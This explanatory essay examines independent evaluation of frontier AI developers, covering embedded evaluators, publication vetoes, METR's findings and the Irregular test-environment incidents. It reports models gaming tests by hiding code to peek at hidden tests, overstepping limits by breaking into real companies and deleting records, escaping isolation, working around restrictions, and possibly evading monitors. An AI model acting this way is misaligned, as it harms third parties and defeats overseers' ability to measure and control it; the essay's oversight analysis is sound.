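Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, divides third-party assessment into two jobs that people often treat as one. Fact generation means producing new information, for example by testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, while evidence analysis means working out what the available facts imply about risk. The jobs require different skills, and he doubts that one organisation needs to do both. He expects outsiders to generate only a small share of the facts that matter when AI becomes most dangerous, and the companies to supply the rest.

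Shlegeris complains that *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, conflates two jobs, generating facts and analyzing overall risk. If he is right that these are separate jobs, skill at testing models won't be enough to make an evaluator a good judge of overall risk, and a good analyst will depend on a company's figures unless someone has access to check them. Most of METR's tests generate facts, while its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are analysis.

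He also describes a practice he calls "evidence-laundering", in which an evaluator reads private evidence and publishes a conclusion without the facts that led to it. He doesn't mean the term as an accusation and would like a better one. A report that private evidence makes the risk look low would count, but a report that a model solved 40 of 50 tasks would not, even if readers had to take the evaluator's word for the number. Evaluators also keep secrets, such as test questions that would be useless once a developer could train a model on them.

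Anthropic argues that some of its information should stay private because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show the information to evaluators and let them publish reasoned conclusions. For a lender or a legislator, this is clearly better than having only the developer's word.

Cotra (2026) gives the main objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which she wrote in a personal capacity while working at METR. She argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI might escape human control, and that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. An accountant can sum up a company's books in a short opinion because other accountants would apply much the same standards. Two careful AI evaluators might disagree about the same evidence, and if that evidence stays private, nobody else can find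 the mistake.

Evaluators also have to decide how to rate a company that discloses too little. If they make their best guess, a company with bad news benefits from withholding it. If they assume the worst, companies can dismiss their ratings as uninformed. Shlegeris gives the example of AI Lab Watch, a project that rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little. Some people at Google DeepMind found the rating less credible as a result.

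### From three weeks with a model to a desk in the office

In April 2025 METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's o3, based on about three weeks of work before the model's release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys AI companies on safety, that its outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the launch candidates. At the time, evaluators typically concentrated on a nearly finished model shortly before its release, when any serious finding would have threatened the launch date. Apollo Research points out that such testing could not have caught faults that arose earlier in development.

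METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using AI internally, rather than any one product. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, those models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against efforts to shut it down. Outside evaluators could not have reached this conclusion by testing released models, because it depends on the companies' internal models and monitoring.

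In September, Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise. Anthropic announced METR's access on October 15. Six METR staff received equipment and a workspace at the company, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

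OpenAI followed on November 16 with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their assignments:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring.
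- Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar faults.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers make safety improvements.

The first three assignments could produce evidence the public has never had, but they are much narrower than what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine a handful of models and selected evaluations. Apollo has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot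 Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with broader access in early 2027, but have not agreed on the details.

Goodfire's role is the hardest to describe as independent assessment. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work for OpenAI. The work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders should not treat help with debugging as an assessment of the finished models.

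### Who can stop a finding from coming out?

Developers can influence an evaluator's report by limiting its scope, vetoing it, removing passages or delaying it. The agreements that evaluators reached in 2026 differ a good deal on these powers.

| Arrangement | Scope | Could the developer block publication? | Control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Internal AI use at four companies | No, but a company could withdraw before approving use of its information | Each company could redact or anonymise its own non-public information |
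| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | One model before release | Yes, where conclusions depended on non-public information | OpenAI reviewed and approved the post |
| METR's October review of Anthropic | One section of an internal risk report | Yes | Anthropic could redact anything |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | AI's effect on the pace of research | No | Anthropic could redact non-public information |
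| Apollo at OpenAI | Covert misbehaviour by models | Not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions, including of evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected alignment evaluations | Yes, for results on internal-only models | OpenAI sees the report first and may request redactions |

A developer's veto over an evaluator's report matters even if the developer never uses it, because the evaluator may soften the report to avoid a veto. METR said it had changed none of its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI's review, and that its informal understanding was that OpenAI was checking only for confidential material. METR also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight, since OpenAI would have had the legal right to block some of METR's conclusions.

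The companies in the Frontier Risk Report had no right to approve the public text, but METR let any company leave the pilot without public notice until that company approved the use of its private information. Readers know that four companies finished, but they can't tell whether a fifth dropped out. METR also disclosed that its need for good working relationships had affected its choices. It pushed back only on relatively important redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, which few auditors would do. Still, a company with a better record gains little when the assessor avoids comparing companies.

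Anthropic's current terms with METR are stronger. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can require redactions, but METR may tell readers about them and say whether the missing material was important to a finding.

OpenAI's agreements contain a similar protection. Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work, a right it calls "meta-transparency". Transluce can ask for more access as it works and will publish what OpenAI granted or refused. These rights help readers decide how much confidence to place in a report, though they don't supply the missing evidence. A report that found no problems and didn't mention these limits would be much more misleading.

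The other terms give OpenAI considerable control. It approves the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. It can also request delays before publication. Apollo cannot publish anything it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Requiring confirmation helps prevent Apollo from publishing an employee's mistaken offhand remark, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the evidence most likely to embarrass it.

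Transluce's agreement has the most serious restriction. Its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish results about it. Such models are often more capable than any model on sale. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company will read them, but the public will have to rely on the committee to act.

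### What METR has found

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what an evaluator can conclude from documents alone. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They read only the company's internal report and had none of the employee-like access that Anthropic announced five days before they published. Like Anthropic, they considered the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, though this was only their best guess and rested mainly on the models not yet being capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

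Anthropic had the right to veto that review and redact any part of it, but did neither. However, the reviewers had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its own report, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. Without those examples, readers cannot judge how much weaker. This is Shlegeris's problem of private evidence, here with evidence that is unfavourable to the developer.

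An earlier METR review appears to have changed Anthropic's account of the risks of automating AI research. In May, METR (2026) judged that part of the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about those risks. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR published its original review together with an updated one. A developer that wants a favourable review has a reason to improve its argument, even if the evaluator cannot require it to.

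For METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company. They conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. One measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into a single score. Since October 2025, that score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data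 gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

METR was convinced most by evidence other than the published index, and Anthropic redacted most of that evidence to avoid helping other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, and if the research really is accelerating, publishing the methods could speed up everyone. But the redactions were extensive, even though Anthropic had presented its redaction rights as narrow. METR provided a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which supports Cotra's objection. Outside experts are most useful when evidence is ambiguous, but they can't see the evidence that was redacted here.

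Access to the private version of Anthropic's report that August revealed that the public version made the company sound more certain than it was. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public wording was not false, but only someone who had read both versions could have pointed out the difference. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

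In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggests that Congress ask to see the full report. This is a sensible way to handle evidence too sensitive to publish, since Congress can demand documents that METR has promised to keep private.

### When access is not the problem

Deep access to a model does not guarantee a useful measurement, as METR found when it tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. For example, it hid code in its trial answers to reveal information about tests it was not supposed to see.

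METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours when it counted the cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The higher estimate is outside the range where METR trusts its tasks. Excluding the attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR concluded that none of these figures was a robust measurement.

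METR still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores from OpenAI, the company under assessment. In Shlegeris's terms, METR had failed to generate the fact it wanted and analysed evidence instead. The judgement was reasonable, but much less independent than a successful test would have been.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misbehaviour, including its attempts to conceal it. But METR added that if later models appeared to behave better, they might only have learned to avoid detection. METR could not rule that out through pre-release testing, because it would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

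Evaluators can use such access to attack the monitoring system and see what it misses. METR lists two such exercises in 2026. One of its employees spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and later a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks on OpenAI's. Each exercise found several previously unknown weaknesses. These results are a good reason to let outsiders attack monitoring systems as well as read reports about them. Developers will also find it harder to dispute a weakness that an attacker can demonstrate than a judgement about overall risk.

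### What can employees tell an evaluator?

Interviews are useful only if employees feel free to speak, and a dispute at OpenAI has made this less certain. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

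The three reject OpenAI's account and accuse it of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

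The two accounts overlap. An employee assigned to brief an evaluator can still pass on something the rules forbid, and a company can enforce a genuine rule in a way that frightens everyone else. Outsiders cannot tell which account fits without knowing what the researchers told METR. Either way, OpenAI's remaining staff have a reason to be careful with the evaluators who arrived a few weeks later. OpenAI's November protocols cover employee discussions, which should at least make it clearer what staff may say. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the pilot's conditions unacceptable.

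A developer could make it safer for staff to talk to evaluators by promising in writing not to punish anyone for answering an evaluator's questions in good faith, and by letting staff speak without a manager present. It could also name someone outside the management chain to settle doubts about confidential material before an employee shares it. Evaluators would then have less need to guess whether an employee's silence means there is nothing to report.

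### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is partly right. Embedded evaluators and resident bank examiners both work among the staff, see confidential material and stay long enough to learn how the company works. But METR lacks an examiner's legal powers and, as Gyges stresses, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

Unlike examiners, who must keep their reports confidential, evaluators such as METR can tell the public that a developer's argument is weak. Customers, legislators and journalists can then respond, and this pressure can work on a company that cares about its reputation. It would be a poor substitute for legal authority, though, if a developer had decided that continuing a dangerous project was worth the criticism.

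Gyges also argues that METR has too few people. In 2012, Thomas Curry, then head of the OCC, told Congress that the agency had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase. METR's November assessment took the equivalent of about half a year of one person's work. Part of this difference is fair, because METR was investigating one question and the examiners were responsible for a whole bank. But even 65 examiners with legal powers were not enough. That year, JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on trades made from its London office, and a Senate investigation later found that the bank had omitted important information about them from its reports to the OCC. An evaluator with fewer people and no right to demand records should expect to miss things that a company wants to hide.

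### Levels of assurance

Readers of an evaluation need to know how much confidence it justifies, which is hard to judge from a list of what the evaluator saw. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for this. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and depend heavily on information from the company. At level 2, they get more access to internal information and look more broadly at the company itself. The higher levels move towards continuous checking, and at level 4 auditors should be able to detect deliberate deception by the company. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

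Most pre-release tests probably belong at level 1. METR's work inside Anthropic looks closer to level 2, at least for the question it investigated, and nothing in the 2026 agreements comes near level 4. The evaluators mostly assume that the companies' records are genuine, which may well be true, but PIP's certifier made the same assumption about PIP's records.

A scale of audit levels would help buyers of AI compare evaluations done on very different terms. A lender choosing between two language models could see that one report was based on a brief test and the other on months of internal access. However, a level 2 audit can conclude that a company's safety case is poor, and the developer might advertise the level, much as software companies advertise a SOC 2 report, while leaving out the finding.

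Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators publicly try to confirm or refute each one, which would keep attention on the findings. Apollo's work at OpenAI follows this approach, with four claims, including "Training did not incentivize subversion". A specific claim like this is much easier to argue about than a general statement that a model is safe, but the developer can still leave out claims it would struggle to defend. Evaluators therefore need a say in which claims they test.

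Moving up the scale would also give outsiders more secrets to protect. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A developer can reasonably ask how well an evaluator secures its computers before letting it connect to the company's most capable models.

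## What happened when an evaluation vendor's test environment was left open?

Outside testing can cause harm if neither the developer nor the vendor checks the test environment. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real companies' systems from test environments built by Irregular, a security firm that tests unreleased models for leading AI developers. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find hidden information. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did.

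Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents across six runs. In the first, four runs hit the same company, whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. Claude obtained credentials there, reached a database of live records and deleted some of them. In the second, software that Claude had published ran on 15 outside systems and gave it a way into a security company. In the third, a model that could not reach its assigned target got into an unrelated company, then stopped when it realised that the company was real.

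| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gets into outside systems, which Anthropic learns only in August |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July |
| May | Google's Gemini hacks three companies during an Irregular test |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test and got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
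| July 23 | Anthropic starts its review and halts all cybersecurity evaluations |
| July 24 | Anthropic has identified all three incidents |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations |
| July 29 | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| Early August | OpenAI and Meta confirm similar incidents |
| August 14 | Irregular publishes its own account |
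| September 18 | Google confirms the Gemini incidents |

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the intrusions at the time, and neither did the two victims that Anthropic had reached by July 30. Anthropic checked for them only because a competitor had disclosed a similar problem.

Anthropic's first search was also incomplete. On September 9, the company reported that it had found the January incident, which the search had missed, while assembling transcripts for METR's outside review. The total rose to four incidents in seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

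Irregular's other clients depended on Irregular to tell them about their incidents. Meta learned of its incident from Irregular, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. Constantin's (2026) *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* reported that Irregular told all four developers in late July. Google's incident was the last to become public. It had happened in May, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a log of such incidents.

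### Misunderstanding or misconfiguration?

Anthropic blamed both a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a "misconfiguration", which are different problems. The first would mean that Anthropic expected a sealed network while Irregular thought it had agreed to supply a connected one, and the second would mean that both wanted a sealed network but someone set it up incorrectly.

Irregular's statements mostly support the second explanation. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). But Irregular also argued in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, and it promised to document each test's setup with its customers "to prevent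 future misunderstandings". Neither company has published the specification they agreed on, so outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributed.

Anthropic acknowledged that carefully validating every route to the internet before the tests, and monitoring the logs live, would have helped to expose the problem sooner. Both companies could also have read the transcripts or network records more thoroughly. Each of the seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work by the model, so a live alert could have given staff hours to intervene.

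Anthropic made matters worse by telling the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, which it had not verified, and by not telling them which systems were off limits. A model that came across a real company therefore had reason to think the company was part of the exercise.

### Irregular's account

Irregular attributed the best-known incident to human error. Its engineers normally check that a fictional company's name does not belong to a real one, but this time they missed a little-known web address. The firm said it typically had 48 to 72 hours to run at least thousands of simulations. It said its monitoring had failed partly because logs from a hacking test are full of attacks, so ordinary security tools flag almost everything. The incidents were also rare, occurring in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

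Forbidden attacks are hard to recognise among permitted ones, but that is a weaker excuse for missing the open connection. If a network is supposed to be sealed, any traffic to a public address is a warning sign, whatever the model is doing.

Security experts criticized Irregular's postmortem. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, computer scientist Alan Woodward objected that it gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the fixes and offered no way to verify them. He also disputed Irregular's claim that the cases were "not materially separate incidents" because they shared an underlying cause. Irregular traced the issue to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic said each of its three incidents involved a different one.

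Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported on August 7 that Irregular had also declined to say whether other clients were affected. Irregular later said that it had already told Google by then. It may have owed Google confidentiality, and a vendor that reveals its clients' problems will lose many of them. These constraints made Irregular the firm least free to describe the problem, though no other firm could see all of it.

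METR could give a more independent account. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December, about twelve weeks after Anthropic announced the agreement. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues was separate and examined Anthropic's risk report.

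### Which step of a bank's process would have caught it?

Banks manage a vendor through a series of steps from planning to exit, and most of these would have missed the open connection.

At the planning stage, a bank considers what could go wrong. Anthropic admitted that a test environment containing only fictional scenarios can appear low-risk, and anyone assessing it quickly would probably have concluded the same. The Basel Committee's definition of a critical service would not have helped much, because it concerns harm to the bank's own viability, operations and legal obligations, and the direct victims here had no relationship with either company.

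Irregular, a specialist that three other leading developers also used, would probably have passed due diligence. Questions about its finances and staffing would not have revealed a missing network control. Anthropic might have learned more by asking Irregular to show how it confirmed that a network was sealed.

A detailed contract could have prevented a misunderstanding by stating whether each test needed the internet and who had to confirm the setting, but it would not have closed the connection. A duty to report incidents would not have helped before July either, because Irregular could not report what it had not noticed.

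Oversight after the contract was signed would have caught the fault, but only if someone had directly tested whether the test network was isolated. The open connection was presumably present in every run of an affected test, even though models rarely misused it. A short program that tried to load a public web page from inside the network could have found the connection before the first run.

Looking for the resulting harm is much less efficient, because it occurred in only six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic generally had automated tools review only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards, and it has not said how large the sample was. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six runs, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. The reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem. The performance measures that companies usually write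 into contracts would have been no better at revealing it, because Irregular could deliver every result within 72 hours even with the connection open.

The last step, exit planning, makes it easier to stop testing, though it doesn't find faults. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on the day it saw the first signs of trouble. A developer with a launch date approaching and no other way to test its model might have hesitated.

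The lender in the earlier example could make a similar mistake. Its testing firm might send 5,000 invented loan applications to the live lending system while both companies believe it is a copy. The lender could prevent this by sending one application first and checking where it arrives.

### What Anthropic now asks of evaluators

Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", rather than trying to pass the blame to its vendor. Bank supervisors expect something close to this from a board. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, Anthropic admitted that its work on containing and monitoring its models had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

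The company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for about a month. It then asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- **Isolation:** Tests should run without internet access by default. The only outside connection should be to the model itself, and the evaluator should verify this before every evaluation.
- **Trial escapes:** Under close supervision, the evaluator should have the model look for weaknesses in the test environment and try to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
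- **Solvable tasks:** The evaluator should confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target often looks for another route.
- **Clear limits:** Prompts should name the permitted targets and actions. They should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that it has no access.
- **Live monitoring:** A monitor that knows the limits should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. It should end any run that breaks them and alert a person.

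The first practice addresses the fault most directly, while the third and fourth address conditions that made it more dangerous. Anthropic says it follows the same rules internally. If a test needs the internet, the company will work with the evaluator to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits. That exception is reasonable because real attackers use the internet, and a sealed test may underestimate what a model can do.

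The weakness is that Anthropic has asked vendors to verify their own environments. It promised in July to do "more rigorous assurance work" with them, but its August post does not describe any inspections. If Anthropic accepts a vendor's word that a network is sealed, it will be relying on the same kind of assurance as before. It could run the web page test itself with almost no effort.

Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. But another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning would have led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A plain record of network connections is less prone to this error.

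The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* notes that Anthropic itself decided when outside testing could resume, and that no independent regulator checks whether such test environments are safe.

### Was outsourcing the cause?

Similar failures have happened without a vendor's test environment. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models escaped isolation by exploiting an unknown software flaw. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, in which the models coordinated through an unauthorised message board. A simple connection test could not have found this flaw, but live monitoring might have cut the hack short.

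On October 9, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites during the company's own evaluations and everyday internal work. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The New York Times, quoted by Willison, reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, which did not process them. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its August review had already found setup errors in its internal test environments. Models had used some of these errors, but none led to a break-in elsewhere.

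The models' behaviour also contributed. In July Anthropic described the Irregular incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models reasoned in a biased way about evidence that the internet was real, and pursued their task recklessly. It regretted relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. An internal team using the same model and open connection could have had the same result.

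There is still some evidence that outsourcing mattered. All four of Anthropic's most serious incidents happened in environments from one vendor, Irregular, though Anthropic's search also covered a vast amount of other work. This may be partly because Irregular's exercises gave models instructions to attack and many hours to do so. But Anthropic was also watching outside tests less closely than much of its internal work, and each company could assume that the other had checked the connection. Outsourcing probably helped the fault last from January to July, though it did not create it.

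The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from several developers, shows that an outside evaluator can do better. Its staff deliberately switched on internet access for a test that began on July 25. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, so knowing that the connection was open did not prevent the problem. However, according to OpenAI (2026), whose model was also involved, AISI's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI detected the problem without waiting for a developer to search its records.

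## Can a company buy its monitoring?

Any company can buy monitoring software like the kind that alerted AISI's staff in July, but a vendor can less easily supply people who know what a warning means for that company's business and have the authority to respond.

Monitoring has five parts. Logging records what a system did. Detection picks out the records that may show a problem, usually by giving each one a score. The alert threshold is the score that triggers a warning. Reviewers then decide whether the problem is real, and someone needs the power to stop the system, or at least the suspect transaction. A weakness in one part can make the others ineffective. Anthropic and Irregular, for example, had records of the models' break-ins for months before anyone read them.

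| Part | What a vendor can supply | What the lender has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Software that collects and stores records | Connections to every system that matters |
| Detection | Rules or models that score each record | A definition of harm in its own business |
| Alert threshold | A default setting and figures on its effects | A decision about how many missed cases to accept |
| Human review | Trained staff for a first look | Knowledge of its customers and lending policy |
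| Power to stop | A switch, or automatic blocking | Authority to use it, and another way to serve customers |

British financial firms have had trouble with all five. They use screening software, often from vendors, to check customers and payments against sanctions lists. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has assessed more than 150 firms' controls since 2022, and its *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) describes what went wrong at some of them. At one bank, a broken data feed left a set of transactions unscreened for an extended period. Another bank's matching rules did not recognise ordinary variants of a sanctioned person's name. In the FCA's own tests, titles and honorifics sometimes pushed a match score below the alert threshold. Analysts at one bank skipped a mandatory escalation because of pressure to meet internal targets. At another, staff identified a customer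 whose assets they had to freeze but did not know how to restrict the accounts, so a debit card payment and a transfer still went through.

A better product might have fixed the matching rules and the scores, but it would not have repaired the bank's data feed, slowed down the analysts or taught staff to freeze an account. These are selected cases, so they don't show how common each failure is. The FCA also found that in several cases firms had to ask their vendor why a name had produced no alert, which suggests they did not understand the control they relied on.

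The buyer is also responsible for matching the product to its business. According to Penningtons' *Recent FCA financial crime enforcement actions*, Starling Bank screened payments with a tool designed to screen customers, and kept a 14-day setting from when it was smaller. A vendor may not know that a client has grown or started using a product for something new. Starling later corrected the problems, and outside testers confirmed that its systems were effective.

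### How many alerts can the staff read?

Serious harm is usually rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the lender's AI assistant handles a million customer conversations a year and does serious harm in 100 of them, for example by telling people they can't apply for a loan when they can. A vendor's detector catches 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will raise 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1 alert in 100 will be real. Reviewing all 10,089 alerts at ten minutes each will take the lender's staff about 1,680 hours, roughly one employee's working year.

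This detector classifies 99% of conversations correctly, so the vendor could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate. But a detector that never raised an alert would be 99.99% accurate. The lender should ask what share of harmful cases the product catches and how many alerts it produces for each one.

Both figures depend on the threshold. Suppose the vendor offers three settings:

| Setting | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms | Review time |
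|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 97 of 100 | 49,995 | About 8,350 hours |
| Default | 90 of 100 | 9,999 | About 1,680 hours |
| Strict | 60 of 100 | 1,000 | About 180 hours |

Moving from the strict setting to the default catches 30 more harmful conversations and takes about 50 hours of review for each. Moving from the default to the sensitive setting catches only 7 more, at about 950 hours each. Fifty hours is easier to justify if the assistant may be helping a thief empty a customer's account than if it has merely been rude. Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding how much harm to tolerate, even if the setting appears in the software as a number between 0 and 100.

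A vendor that sets the alert threshold for a lender does so without knowing how serious the harm would be for the lender's customers. The vendor's own interests may also affect its choice. Clients notice false alarms every day but seldom learn about missed cases, so a vendor that wants its contract renewed may set the threshold too high, while one that fears blame after a disaster may set it too low and leave its client with more alerts than anyone can read.

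The right setting also depends on how much time the lender's reviewers have. If they have only 180 hours a year, they can read about a tenth of the alerts at the default setting. Reading in random order, they would find about 10 of the 100 harmful conversations. At the strict setting, which looks worse in the vendor's brochure, they could read every alert and find 60. They could narrow this gap by reading the highest-scoring alerts first, if the vendor shows its clients the scores.

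The FCA lists relying on old vendor settings without reassessment or proper oversight as poor practice. A lender can avoid this by having a named executive approve the threshold, with the expected number of missed cases written next to it.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have published better evidence about a detector they bought than most buyers of AI monitoring will see. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model monitors patients rather than an AI system, but a hospital that buys it faces the same problems with thresholds and review. Epic had developed and validated it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted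 it.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model. They compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, as HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reported. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. A coin flip would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

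Patient Safety Solutions notes that the model raised alerts on 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those who had sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

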